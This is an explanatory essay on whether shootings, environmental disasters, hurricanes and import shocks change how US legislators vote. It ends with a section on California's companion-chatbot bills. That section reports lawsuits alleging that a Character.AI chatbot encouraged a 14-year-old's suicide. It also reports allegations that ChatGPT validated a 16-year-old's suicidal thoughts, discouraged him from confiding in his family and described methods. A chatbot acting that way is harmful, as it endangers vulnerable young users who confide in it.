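A shooting does not push more legislators to vote for stricter gun laws, even though most Americans tell pollsters that they want them. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2014) argue in *Guns and Votes* that legislators respond to a minority who care intensely about guns. Most people who favour gun control choose candidates on other issues, such as the economy, while many gun-rights supporters vote on guns alone. Supporting a popular restriction can therefore lose a politician more votes than it wins.

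In one model, a senator cares about both policy and keeping office. A senator who favours gun control votes for it early in the term, then against it as the election approaches. This happens only if the state's pro-gun minority is medium-sized. The senator can ignore a very small minority, and votes with a very large one throughout the term. Senators who already oppose gun control have no reason to switch.

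US senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up every two years, so on any vote some senators are closer to an election than others. Researchers examined gun votes from 1993 to 2010, as they explain in ProMarket. The later version of their paper, *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (2019), reports that Democrats in the last two years of their terms were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote pro-gun than Democrats at earlier stages. The difference was about 10 points when the researchers followed the same senators over time. Tom Harkin of Iowa, for example, took the pro-gun side only once, in 2008, on the one gun vote that fell in the last two years of a term.

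Democrats who were retiring or held very safe seats did not change how they voted, which suggests that the other Democrats changed their votes to help win re-election. Neither party shifted on abortion as elections approached, which the researchers attribute to minorities of voters with intense views on both sides.

This is good evidence that electoral pressure can change votes on guns, but only among Democrats. Republicans voted the same way throughout their terms, and the model assumes they voted for what they wanted. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that Republicans would back gun control after a shooting if they did not fear the voters. The time left until the next election might also matter less in state legislatures, where many members face re-election every two years.

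### Campaign money after school shootings

Gun-policy political action committees (PACs), which raise money to spend on elections, also contribute more after some shootings. Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue (2026), in *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs*, found that pro-gun PACs contributed 31% more to US House candidates in a district after a fatal school shooting there, and gun-safety PACs contributed 20% more. When the shooting happened within two months of Election Day, the increases were 2,820% and 917%, respectively.

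These percentages make the change look larger than it was. *Financial Firepower* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covers only pro-gun PACs but gives more detail. Its main result applies to districts where the last election was within five points, and to months in which contributions reached at least $10,000. The researchers found no effect in the full data, which include small contributions. Even in the competitive districts, pro-gun PACs made only about 0.026 more large contributions a month, or less than one extra contribution over the two years that the researchers counted as affected.

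Giffords' *The Gun Lobby Spends Big to Stop Reforms After Mass Shootings* quotes Baldwin and colleagues, who call the contributions "strategic interventions timed to neutralize the political fallout of focusing events". The timing does suggest strategy, but the researchers studied money and elections, not how the recipients voted. They found no significant change in contributions after mass shootings outside schools, and about 80% of the fatal school shootings in competitive districts killed one person. The spending is therefore a poor explanation for why votes did not change after the mass shootings that Chen and Kappelman studied.

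According to Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges—and Congress Stays Stuck*, gun-safety groups began to respond as quickly as pro-gun groups after the 2018 Parkland shooting, and the two sides often cancel each other out.

### What voters near a shooting do

Legislators would have more reason to change position if a shooting changed who voted or whom voters chose. Kelsey Shoub and Kevin Morris used nearly half a billion voter records to compare neighbourhoods near mass shootings that happened shortly before the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections with those near shootings that happened shortly after. According to UMass Amherst's summary, *Mass Shootings Spur Local Voter Turnout but Don’t Sway Presidential Vote Choices*, turnout rose by up to 10 percentage points within half a mile of a shooting, but the effect disappeared beyond about five miles. The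 increase came mainly in heavily Democratic areas, and support for the presidential candidates did not change.

That gives most legislators little to fear. A half-mile circle covers only a small part of a typical legislative district, and extra votes in a heavily Democratic neighbourhood mostly go to a party that already supports gun control. Shoub and Morris told Washington Square News (2025) that the effect was unlikely to shift a congressional race, though it might affect one for city council. They also define a mass shooting much more broadly than Chen and Kappelman do. They count any incident in which at least four people were shot, including gang shootings and incidents in which nobody died (Hedrih, 2025, *Mass shootings increase local voter turnout but do not shift presidential choices*).

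Other studies of elections disagree. Hassell, Holbein and colleagues (2020) found in *Mobilize for Our Lives?* that school shootings had little or no effect on registration, turnout or results. García-Montoya, Arjona and Lacombe (2022) also found no change in turnout after rampage-style school shootings, but estimated that the Democratic vote share rose by nearly five percentage points. A shift that large would threaten many Republicans in close seats. But Markarian and Newman (2024) describe recent research in *Exposure to Mass Shootings and Voting Directly on Gun Policy* as finding no effect on Democratic vote shares.

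Markarian and Newman also point out that support for Democrats measures demand for gun control only indirectly. A voter may want stricter gun laws and still vote Republican for other reasons. Shoub and Morris found some evidence of this in California, where precincts near a recent mass shooting were more supportive of Proposition 63, a 2016 ballot measure that required background checks for ammunition buyers. They did not find this pattern for other liberal measures on the ballot. They treat the result as a correlation, since the precincts may have differed in other ways.

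Public interest in gun policy rises after the most famous shootings, but only briefly. Reny and colleagues (2023), in *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans’ engagement with gun policy*, found large spikes in signatures on gun-control petitions after heavily publicised shootings and little change after others. Interest in gun reform peaks within four days, according to *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms*, while most legislatures take weeks or months to reach a vote.

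Public support for gun measures may have little room to grow. *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,000 American adults read about a fictional shooting, with or without a Republican politician's response, or read nothing. None of the responses changed support for six gun measures. Most Republicans in the survey already supported five of the six. If Republican legislators vote against measures that most of their own voters favour, more public support may do little to change their votes.

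### Florida after Parkland

Legislators sometimes pass gun restrictions after a shooting even when Republicans hold the majority. Florida's Republican-controlled legislature did so within a month of February 14, 2018, when a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland. The official bill history, the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 7026* (2018), shows that the Senate approved the bill by 20 votes to 18 on March 5 and the House by 67 to 50 on March 7. The governor, Rick Scott, signed it on March 9.

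The law raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21, with exceptions for soldiers and police officers. It also banned bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster, and introduced a three-day waiting period for most gun purchases, according to Vote Smart's *Establishes the Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School Public Safety Act*. Other parts of the law did not restrict guns. They set aside $400 million, mostly for school safety and mental health, and allowed sheriffs to train and arm some school employees.

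The vote did not follow party lines. On March 6 the House rejected 32 amendments, and the Democratic proposals typically won about 40 votes, roughly the number of Democrats in the chamber. The next day 50 members voted against the bill itself, so at least eight of them must have been Republicans. Many Democrats also voted no, largely because they objected to arming school staff. Members could therefore vote no because they thought the bill restricted guns too much or because they wanted a stricter one.

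The clearest change was in which proposals the leaders allowed to reach the floor. In the same session, separate bills to ban bump stocks and to let courts temporarily remove guns from dangerous people died in committee in both chambers. Legislators passed both measures only as part of the package, which the Senate Rules Committee introduced itself. The package's money and armed guards probably also made the restrictions easier for some Republicans to accept.

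Some members may have changed their minds too. Bill Galvano, the Republican senator who led work on the bill, said in Florida Trend's *Florida Senate passes Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School Public Safety Act* that meeting survivors had had "a tremendous impact on each and every Senator". The bill passed the Senate by two votes, so one senator's change of mind could have decided the outcome. But members had not voted on the same restrictions before Parkland, so the final tally does not show who changed position. Chen and Kappelman's estimate for Parkland also does not establish whether anyone did.

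### Congress in 2013 and 2022

Votes in Congress are a better comparison, because many of the same senators voted after two different school shootings. In April 2013, four months after Sandy Hook, the Senate considered an amendment by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican. It would have required background checks for all sales at gun shows and online, but not for other private sales (The Washington Times, 2013). Senators voted 54 to 46 in favour (Congressional Record, 2013), but the amendment failed because it needed 60 votes.

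In May 2022, gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 21 at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later, Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act. All the Democrats voted for it, as did 15 Republican senators (NBC News, quoted in Joe.My.God., 2022) and 14 House Republicans (Roll Call, *House clears bipartisan gun violence reduction measure*, 2022). The party figures for 2013 come from ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97*.

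| Vote | Democrats for | Republicans for | Democrats against | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, April 2013 (failed) | 50 | 4 | 5 | 41 |
| Senate, June 2022 (passed) | 50 | 15 | 0 | 33 |
| House, June 2022 (passed) | 220 | 14 | 0 | 193 |

The Senate figures for Democrats include two independents who caucused with them. The five Democratic votes against the 2013 amendment include that of Harry Reid, the majority leader, who supported the amendment but voted no for procedural reasons.

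The other four Democrats came from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, where gun ownership is common. Three of their seats were up for election in 2014, as *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2013) would have predicted. But Democrats from Louisiana and North Carolina whose seats were also up that year voted yes. By 2022 Republicans held all four seats, so Democrats were unanimous that year because the opponents in their party had been replaced, not because they had changed their minds.

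For Republicans, the rise from four votes to 15 looks more like senators changing their position. Seven of the 15 had voted against the 2013 amendment: Roy Blunt, Richard Burr, John Cornyn, Lindsey Graham, Mitch McConnell, Lisa Murkowski and Rob Portman. Two others, Toomey and Susan Collins, had voted for it, and the remaining six had joined the Senate since.

But the seven were voting on a very different bill in 2022. The act strengthened checks on buyers under 21, gave states money for programmes such as temporary gun removal, and paid for mental health care and school security. It did not extend background checks to all gun-show and online sales. A senator who thought the 2013 amendment went too far could support this package without having changed position.

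The Senate had already come close to an ideal test by voting twice on the same proposal. In December 2015, the day after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, it again rejected the Manchin–Toomey amendment, by 50 votes to 48. The only Republicans in favour were the four who had supported it in 2013, despite several more mass shootings in the two and a half years between the votes. However, senators had little time to reconsider after the San Bernardino shooting.

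Who schedules votes explains less here than in Florida. Democrats controlled the Senate in both 2013 and 2022 and could bring a gun bill to the floor, but they needed Republican votes to reach 60. In 2022 McConnell, the Republican leader, supported the negotiations. His support made it somewhat safer politically for other Republicans to vote for the bill, and its milder terms gave them less to defend to their voters.

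Elections also seem to have affected the 2022 vote. Only two of the 15 Republican senators seeking re-election that November voted for the act, compared with four of the five who were retiring. The numbers are small, and the retiring senators may have been more moderate anyway, but the pattern suggests that some Republicans might have supported the act if they had not been seeking re-election.

Two of the 14 House Republicans who voted yes had a local connection to the shootings. Tony Gonzales represented Uvalde, and Chris Jacobs represented suburbs of Buffalo. Jacobs more clearly changed his position. He had won his seat with the National Rifle Association's support, but after the Buffalo shooting he backed a ban on assault weapons. Local Republicans turned against him, and within about a week he ended his re-election campaign.

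## Votes in Congress after environmental disasters, hurricanes and import shocks

Studies of Congress suggest that the lack of a shift in votes after mass shootings is not peculiar to guns, even though guns are an unusually polarised issue in the United States. After five famous environmental disasters, members of the House of Representatives were, on average, less likely to take the environmental side on bills tied to the disasters than on other environmental bills. Researchers who studied more local shocks, such as deadly storms and competition from Chinese imports, found that members did change their votes, but the effects were mostly small.

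### House votes after five disasters

*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) tested whether five disasters made representatives more likely to vote for stricter rules. The first was at Love Canal, New York, where residents near an old chemical dump reported cancers and birth defects, and the state declared an emergency in 1978. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island followed in 1979. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The last two were the 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl, in what is now Ukraine, and the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska.

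The study uses 380 House votes from 1973 to 2002. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, had chosen these votes for its annual scorecard and identified the pro-environment side in each. Kahn read up on every bill and classed 15 of the votes as tied to one of the disasters, because they concerned a related danger and came fairly soon afterwards. The other 365 votes served as the comparison, in a model of this form:

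probability of a pro-environment vote = member + year + B × disaster-linked bill + ideology

B is the difference between votes on disaster-linked bills and votes on other environmental bills in the same year, after adjusting for each representative's usual position, the year and general ideology. If a representative took the environmental side in 60% of the other votes in 1989 but in only 50% of those linked to the *Exxon Valdez*, that member's difference would be −10 percentage points.

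Kahn estimated B at −5.4 percentage points. Representatives were also 2.1 points more likely to miss a disaster-linked vote; the average absence rate was 9.8%. Kahn suspects that some representatives who opposed regulation stayed away so that their opponent in the next election could not use the vote against them.

The results behind the average differ greatly between disasters. Representatives were 15.1 points more likely to take the environmental side on bills linked to Love Canal, but 27 points less likely on bills linked to Chernobyl. The tallies of the 15 votes also vary widely.

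| Disaster | Linked votes | Share of voting members on the environmental side | Votes that side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love Canal | 3 | 55% to 75% | 3 |
| Three Mile Island | 4 | 35% to 57% | 1 |
| Bhopal | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Chernobyl | 3 | 28% to 46% | 0 |
| *Exxon Valdez* | 4 | 48% to 64% | 3 |

The Bhopal vote created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of factories' emissions of dangerous chemicals. The measure passed by 212 votes to 211.

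The −5.4 figure is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. The study includes well over 100,000 individual votes, but only 15 disaster-linked questions. If one of those questions was unusual, it affected the votes of about 400 members at once. Kahn's standard errors account for correlation among one member's votes in the same year, but not among different members' votes on the same bill.

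The method would also miss some real changes of mind. If the *Exxon Valdez* spill made a representative more favourable to every environmental bill in 1989, the comparison votes would shift along with the disaster-linked ones, and B would not change. The gun study similarly misses shifts that all legislators share.

### Did the bills go too far?

Kahn attributes the drop in pro-environment votes after disasters to the bills being stricter. The most environmentally minded members expect their colleagues to be more receptive after a disaster, so they propose stricter laws than usual. Moderates who normally take the environmental side then vote no. "Environmental disasters polarize the Congress; they're not uniting Congress," Kahn said in UCLA's *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*. Kahn added that the disasters had not led to less regulation.

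The main evidence comes from the bills' sponsors. Sponsors of disaster-linked bills took the environmental side in about 73% of all their votes, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills. Bills from greener sponsors tended to attract fewer pro-environment votes. Kahn had data on sponsors only up to 1998, and for that period the estimate of B was −3.3 points. When the model controlled for the sponsor's record, the estimate shrank to −0.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

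If this explanation is right, the negative estimate is very weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. A representative could become more favourable to regulation and still vote no, like the legislator in the earlier example who faced a stricter bill.

Besides strictness, the 15 votes differed in whether the environmental side wanted a change. In four of them, it was resisting amendments that would have weakened protections, such as one in 1982 to exempt businesses that handled small amounts of hazardous waste. Overreach cannot explain votes like these, because the environmental side was not proposing anything. It won all four, but only four of the 11 votes in which it wanted a change. Members' positions evidently depended a great deal on the specific proposal being voted on.

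Some of the votes are also only loosely linked to disasters. Two of the three Chernobyl votes concerned the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The act was due to expire on August 1, 1987, so Congress would probably have debated it that summer even without Chernobyl. The third vote concerned emergency plans at two plants, one in New Hampshire and one in New York. The low support for the environmental side in these votes may have more to do with nuclear power as an issue than with the accident.

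Votes on nuclear liability do allow one comparison of similar proposals before and after a disaster. In December 1975, before either nuclear accident, the House voted 217 to 176 against removing the limit on the industry's liability. In July 1987, it voted 300 to 119 against an amendment to make plant owners compensate victims in full. About 130 representatives voted on both proposals. Of these, 25 switched from supporting greater liability to opposing it, and five switched the other way.

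These 30 members changed their votes, but most moved in the opposite direction from what the popular version of the theory would predict. The comparison is weak evidence about the accidents' effect because the votes were almost 12 years apart, the proposals were not identical, and every member had lived through both accidents, so there was no unaffected group.

Kahn argues that disasters polarise Congress, partly because liberal members were more likely to support the disaster-linked bills and conservative members less likely. But a stricter bill can split a chamber this way even if no member's views have changed. When Kahn compared the parties directly, Democrats and Republicans responded roughly the same way to every disaster except Bhopal, where Democrats were 6.5 points more likely to take the environmental side and Republicans 16.1 points less likely.

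The split by campaign money is clearer. Representatives who received nothing from corporations were 5.7 points more likely to take the environmental side on disaster-linked bills than on others. That figure fell by 7.5 points for every additional ten percentage points of a member's contributions that came from corporations. This analysis covers only about half of the representatives, and companies may give more to members who already share their views on regulation.

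The simpler explanation for the lost votes is that the bills are too different to compare, though overreach may well explain some of them. Either way, the study gives no good reason to think the disasters made representatives less supportive of environmental protection.

### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

The law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill shows that a disaster's apparent effect on Congress depends on which votes a researcher counts. Matejova (2023) notes in *Silver Linings* that Congress repeatedly failed to pass a federal oil-spill law in the 1970s, despite other large spills in US waters. The House and Senate could not agree on its terms. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on March 24, 1989, both chambers passed bills within eight months.

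According to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, the House bill, HR 1465, was introduced eight days before the spill, so the proposal was not a response to it. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

| Date | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 8, 1989 | House | Remove provisions on states' authority over cleanups | 151 | 270 |
| November 8, 1989 | House | Protect state oil-spill laws from federal preemption | 279 | 143 |
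| November 8, 1989 | House | Ban state liability limits higher than the federal ones | 171 | 252 |
| November 8, 1989 | House | Remove liability limits for spills caused by negligence | 213 | 207 |
| November 9, 1989 | House | Remove liability limits for spills caused by negligence | 185 | 197 |
| November 9, 1989 | House | Pass the bill | 375 | 5 |
| August 2, 1990 | Senate | Pass the final version | 99 | 0 |
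| August 3, 1990 | House | End debate on the rules for considering the final version | 281 | 82 |
| August 3, 1990 | House | Pass the final version | 360 | 0 |

Several amendments dealt with preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Some states required whoever spilled oil to pay the full cost of cleanup, and most representatives wanted to let those laws stand.

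Kahn's data include four of these votes, all on contested amendments. They leave out the 375–5 vote to pass the bill, because the League of Conservation Voters rarely scored near-unanimous votes. They also leave out a 350–10 vote after Three Mile Island to spend more on training nuclear inspectors. If disasters make near-unanimous votes more common, a study based on the League's scorecard will understate the support that followed the disasters.

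The two votes on negligence also show that a close result can change for reasons other than the spill. The House narrowly adopted the amendment on November 8 and rejected what appears to be almost the same amendment the next day, when 38 fewer members voted.

The initial attention to the spill was not enough to get the law passed. In June 1990, more than a year after the spill, Crow (1990) wrote in *Watching Washington: Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that little had happened since House and Senate negotiators began trying to reconcile their bills. Crow thought new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston, Texas, might push Congress to act. One of them, the *Mega Borg* fire, released 5.1 million gallons of oil, and a collision near Houston in late July spilled at least 700,000 more, according to NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency. Both chambers had passed the final version within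 a week of that collision.

In *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, Moorman and Stone attribute the unanimous votes to public concern about the *Exxon Valdez* and three other spills within a single 24-hour period. They also describe the act as a compromise on several hotly debated provisions, so its milder terms probably also helped.

The unanimous votes are almost no evidence of whether the spill changed members' minds. A member who had always wanted the law, one whom the spill had persuaded, and one who disliked the law but saw no point in opposing it would all have voted yes. According to Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 670*, 82 representatives voted earlier on August 3 against ending debate on the rules for considering the act, yet none voted against the act itself. This hints at how much disagreement a unanimous vote can hide, though some of the 82 may have objected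 only to the procedure.

Each chamber could have had a majority for some version of an oil-spill law while the two disagreed about liability or preemption, so the deadlock did not mean that most members had opposed such a law. The spill clearly made compromise more urgent. It may also have changed some members' minds, but there was no earlier vote on the same terms for comparison.

### Sponsoring climate bills after a hurricane

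Hurricanes, like mass shootings, hit some districts and miss others. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2019) studied House members from 1989 to 2014, comparing those whose districts had been hit by one of 37 hurricanes with other members. They controlled for permanent differences between districts and changes from year to year. A storm's exact path is largely a matter of luck, so other differences between the two groups should not distort the comparison much.

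The researchers counted how many bills to limit climate change each member sponsored (introduced) or cosponsored (formally signed on to), not how members voted. The average was about 1.3 bills a year. In the year after a hurricane, it rose by about 0.2, or almost 15%, which is one extra bill for every five affected members. In 2018, for example, the Florida Republican Carlos Curbelo introduced a bill to tax greenhouse gas emissions, the year after Hurricane Irma badly damaged his district.

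Sponsoring a bill is very different from voting for it. A member can sponsor a bill that will never reach the floor, so sponsoring it may demand little of the member and change nothing. Members can also sign on to as many bills as they like.

Members who already had strong environmental records responded most. Gagliarducci and colleagues conclude that hurricanes made existing supporters more active but did not generally persuade sceptics. Republicans also responded, but less than Democrats. Affected members sponsored about 6% fewer bills on other environmental subjects, which suggests that some of the new activity replaced existing work.

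The increase lasted at least four years after the hurricane, although the later estimates are imprecise. Voters' support for climate regulation seemed to fade within two years, so the researchers think hurricanes permanently changed politicians' beliefs. Another possible explanation is that members who sign on to a bill tend to do so again when someone reintroduces it in the next Congress, whether or not they are still thinking about the hurricane.

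A revised version of the study extends the data to 2020 and finds a similar increase, of about 0.17 bills on an average of 1.05. In the first version, tornadoes had no effect on climate bills. The researchers took this as a sign that members were responding to the risk of climate change, which people associate more with hurricanes. But in the *Online Appendix* to the revised version (2025), tornadoes have about as large an effect as hurricanes. The researchers suggest that tornadoes may attract similar media attention, which makes it less clear that members were responding to climate risk.

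The evidence that voters punished these members also weakened. In the first version, members lost about 1.7 percentage points in the next election for each climate bill they supported after a hurricane. In the revised version, the estimated loss is about 0.6 points and not statistically significant, though each bill was still associated with a fall of about 7% in campaign contributions from individuals. Most of the estimates for whether the bills reached the floor are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

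Despite these doubts, hurricanes do seem to have prompted members of Congress to sponsor more bills, whereas Chen and Kappelman found no such increase among state legislators after shootings. This difference in sponsorship is not evidence of a difference in votes.

### Voting after unusual weather and deadly disasters

Two other studies did examine votes. In *Weather, Salience of Climate Change and Congressional Voting*, Herrnstadt and Muehlegger (2013) looked at 215 House and Senate votes on the environment between 2004 and 2011, taken from the same scorecards that Kahn used. They asked whether members were more likely to take the environmental side when their home state had recently had unusual weather for the time of year.

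When winter snowfall was one standard deviation below normal, members of Congress were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the environmental side. Unusually cold weather had the opposite effect.

The researchers also measured salience by Google searches for "climate change" and "global warming". To avoid counting searches prompted by the votes themselves, they estimated how much of each state's search activity the previous four weeks of weather could explain, and compared only that part with members' votes. A rise of one standard deviation in searches went with a 6.6-point increase in pro-environment voting, but the figure fell to 1.8 points when the researchers compared only votes from the same month. The smaller estimate is more credible because it removes national trends in politics and the weather.

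Herrnstadt and Muehlegger ran the same test on 350 votes about other subjects, including immigration and the minimum wage, and found no clear relationship. This suggests that members had not simply become more liberal when the weather was unusual. The researchers also found no sign that Congress scheduled environmental votes to follow extreme weather.

Democrats responded more than Republicans. The effect was clearest among members who took the environmental side more than half the time and weaker among those who almost always did, which is consistent with a ceiling effect. The study does not establish how long the response lasted. It relates votes to weather from the preceding weeks, so some members may have voted differently only while the weather was on people's minds.

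The closest parallel to the gun study is a paper on disasters that kill or injure people. *Climate-Related Natural Disasters and Voting Behavior* (Elliott, Nguyen-Tien and colleagues, 2023) tracked the annual scores, from 0 to 100, that the League of Conservation Voters gave 381 US senators between 1971 and 2014. It counted a state as affected if deaths and injuries from floods, storms and other climate-related disasters, relative to the state's population, reached a level expected only once in ten years. It compared each senator's scores within a single six-year term, so the results reflect sitting senators changing how they voted, not new senators replacing them.

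Senators' scores rose by 2.24 points two years after such a disaster, with a standard error of 0.78. Scores did not change measurably in the year of the disaster, or one or three years after it. Unusually large losses of property and crops had no effect at any point. The 2.24-point rise was about a twentieth of the average gap between Democrats and other senators, which was 46 points.

The two-year delay is puzzling. Elliott and colleagues suggest that counting the losses, building outside pressure and bringing bills to a vote all take time. But they also found that major environmental legislation took an average of only 118 days from introduction to a Senate vote, which explains little of the delay. Among votes on climate-related subjects since 1990, they found an increase in the year of the disaster as well. The result also depends on how rare a disaster has to be to count. It was statistically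 significant for levels expected once every six to 11 years, but not for more common or rarer ones.

Other checks support the finding. The researchers randomly reassigned the disasters to different years 1,000 times, and only about 0.5% of the reassignments produced an effect as extreme as the real two-year effect. Disasters in neighbouring states or before a senator took office made no difference. Votes on environmental subjects unrelated to climate did not change either.

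These two studies avoid the main problem with Kahn's because they compare affected and unaffected members voting on largely the same bills at the same time. A bill's strictness should influence both groups, so if affected members vote differently from the rest, the content of the bills is unlikely to be the reason.

They also make the gun result look less exceptional. The 2.24-point increase is about one-fifteenth of a standard deviation in senators' scores. The gun study could rule out only shifts more than about twice that size, so it could easily have missed an effect this small. The scales measure different things, but mass shootings quite possibly move state legislators about as much as deadly disasters move senators.

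### Trade votes in districts hit by Chinese imports

Import competition closes factories over years, and there is no moment when everyone learns of the harm, so it is not a focusing event. Researchers can still study it in a similar way because it hurts some districts far more than others.

Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, examined House votes from 1990 to 2010. Competition from Chinese imports led representatives of the affected districts to cast more protectionist votes on trade bills, but did not change their votes on other issues. *From Tiananmen to outsourcing*, an article in the *Journal of Contemporary China*, similarly found that legislators from hard-hit districts took more hostile positions towards China.

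The import shocks did not make incumbents more likely to lose their seats or face a primary challenge, and they did not change which party held the district. Feigenbaum and Hall suggest that representatives protected themselves by changing their votes on trade. Votes changed most in districts where the incumbent was most at risk, which supports this explanation. This is good evidence that representatives voted strategically, but not that they were persuaded, since a representative could vote for tariffs to keep the seat while still believing that free trade was better for the country.

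### What the shocks that changed votes had in common

In all three studies of local shocks and votes, members of Congress changed their votes only on subjects related to the harm. Import competition affected trade votes, deadly disasters affected climate-related votes, and unusual weather affected environmental votes.

The harm also usually had to reach the member's own constituents. Disasters in neighbouring states did not affect senators, and in the revised hurricane study, storms in adjacent districts had no clear effect on sponsorship. Distance may help explain why Love Canal helped the environmental side in the House much more than Chernobyl did. Hazardous waste sites were found across the United States, and representatives from the Northeast and from manufacturing states were especially likely to support the Love Canal bills.

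The benefits a bill offered those constituents may matter just as much. The main Love Canal bill created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic sites, with 86% of the money coming from taxes on the oil and chemical industries. Trade protection was meant to save local jobs, whereas the nuclear liability amendments offered compensation for an accident that might never happen.

This could also explain why economic losses changed votes on trade but not on the environment. A tariff is meant to help a district that has lost its factories, whereas a pollution law does not rebuild a flooded town and may even compete with rebuilding for money, as in the model by Galanis and colleagues. The number of deaths matters less consistently. Senators' votes changed after unusual deaths and injuries, but import competition changed votes without a disaster.

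Representatives in danger of losing their seats changed their trade votes the most after import shocks, but the members who sponsored more climate bills after a hurricane were in safe seats. This is probably because voters in districts hit by imports wanted protection, whereas a member who supported climate bills could lose donations and perhaps votes. A vulnerable legislator therefore has a reason to respond to a shock only if the voters who could remove them want the bill.

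These features tend to occur together, and Kahn's study covers only 15 votes across five disasters, so the data cannot show which feature matters most. Love Canal, for example, was closer to home than Chernobyl, represented a more widespread problem, and was followed by a bill that offered more to individual districts.

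## Deaths linked to chatbots and the votes on child-safety bills

Since late 2024, several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of children who had confided in chatbots. Legislators have since voted by large majorities to regulate companion chatbots, AI programs designed to hold personal or emotional conversations with a user over time. Most of these legislators had never voted on the subject, so their votes can't be compared with earlier ones. California is an exception because its legislature voted on three chatbot bills in 2025 and 2026. Several Republicans there who had voted no at first later voted yes, in some cases on a stricter bill.

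### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024. He had formed a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users design characters and talk to them. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the service. His family alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, according to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026).

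Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He first used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, for schoolwork, but the conversations became more personal. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025, according to their lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project (2025). They allege that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. OpenAI contends that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The case was still pending in April 2026.

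The public learned of both deaths from the lawsuits, eight months after Setzer died and four months after Raine did. The lawsuit dates therefore matter more than the dates of the deaths for tracing any effect on votes.

On September 16, 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine and a third parent testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Raine (2025) told the senators in *Written Testimony* that ChatGPT had "spent months coaching" his son "towards suicide". Garcia said she was the first person in the country to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a child's suicide.

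### California's SB 243

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). That was three months after Garcia's lawsuit. Padilla cited Setzer's death as a reason for the bill, and Garcia joined him twice in 2025 to campaign for it. Setzer's death may well have helped put the bill on the agenda. Raine died more than two months after Padilla introduced the bill, too late to have had that effect, but his death became public about two weeks before the final votes.

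The bill became much milder as it was revised. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes the April 2025 version, which limited rewards that keep people talking to a chatbot and required regular audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the limits on rewards would restrict what chatbots could say to adults as well as children. The July 3 version still required companies to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of keeping users engaged. It also required every chatbot to disclose that it was artificial before a conversation began and every three hours after that.

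On August 27, the day after the Raines sued, Senator Steve Padilla wrote to the other legislators about Adam. He argued that the case made it necessary for SB 243 to keep covering general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use as companions even though companies do not market them that way (Senator Steve Padilla's office, 2025).

Eight days later, the Assembly narrowed the bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) lists the changes and the remaining requirements. The amendments removed the audits, exempted some products, and required a company to disclose that its chatbot was artificial only if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Companies still had to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who expressed suicidal thoughts to crisis services. For users they knew to be minors,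 they also had to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind them every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation could sue for at least $1,000.

The harm had become more prominent while the bill became milder, the reverse of what Kahn thought had happened after environmental disasters. Padilla's letter may still have helped to prevent further cuts. The final definition covers any non-exempt AI system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", whether or not a company sells it as a companion.

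### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

Democratic Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sponsored a stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same session. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), it would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, having sexual conversations, and putting a child's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or safety.

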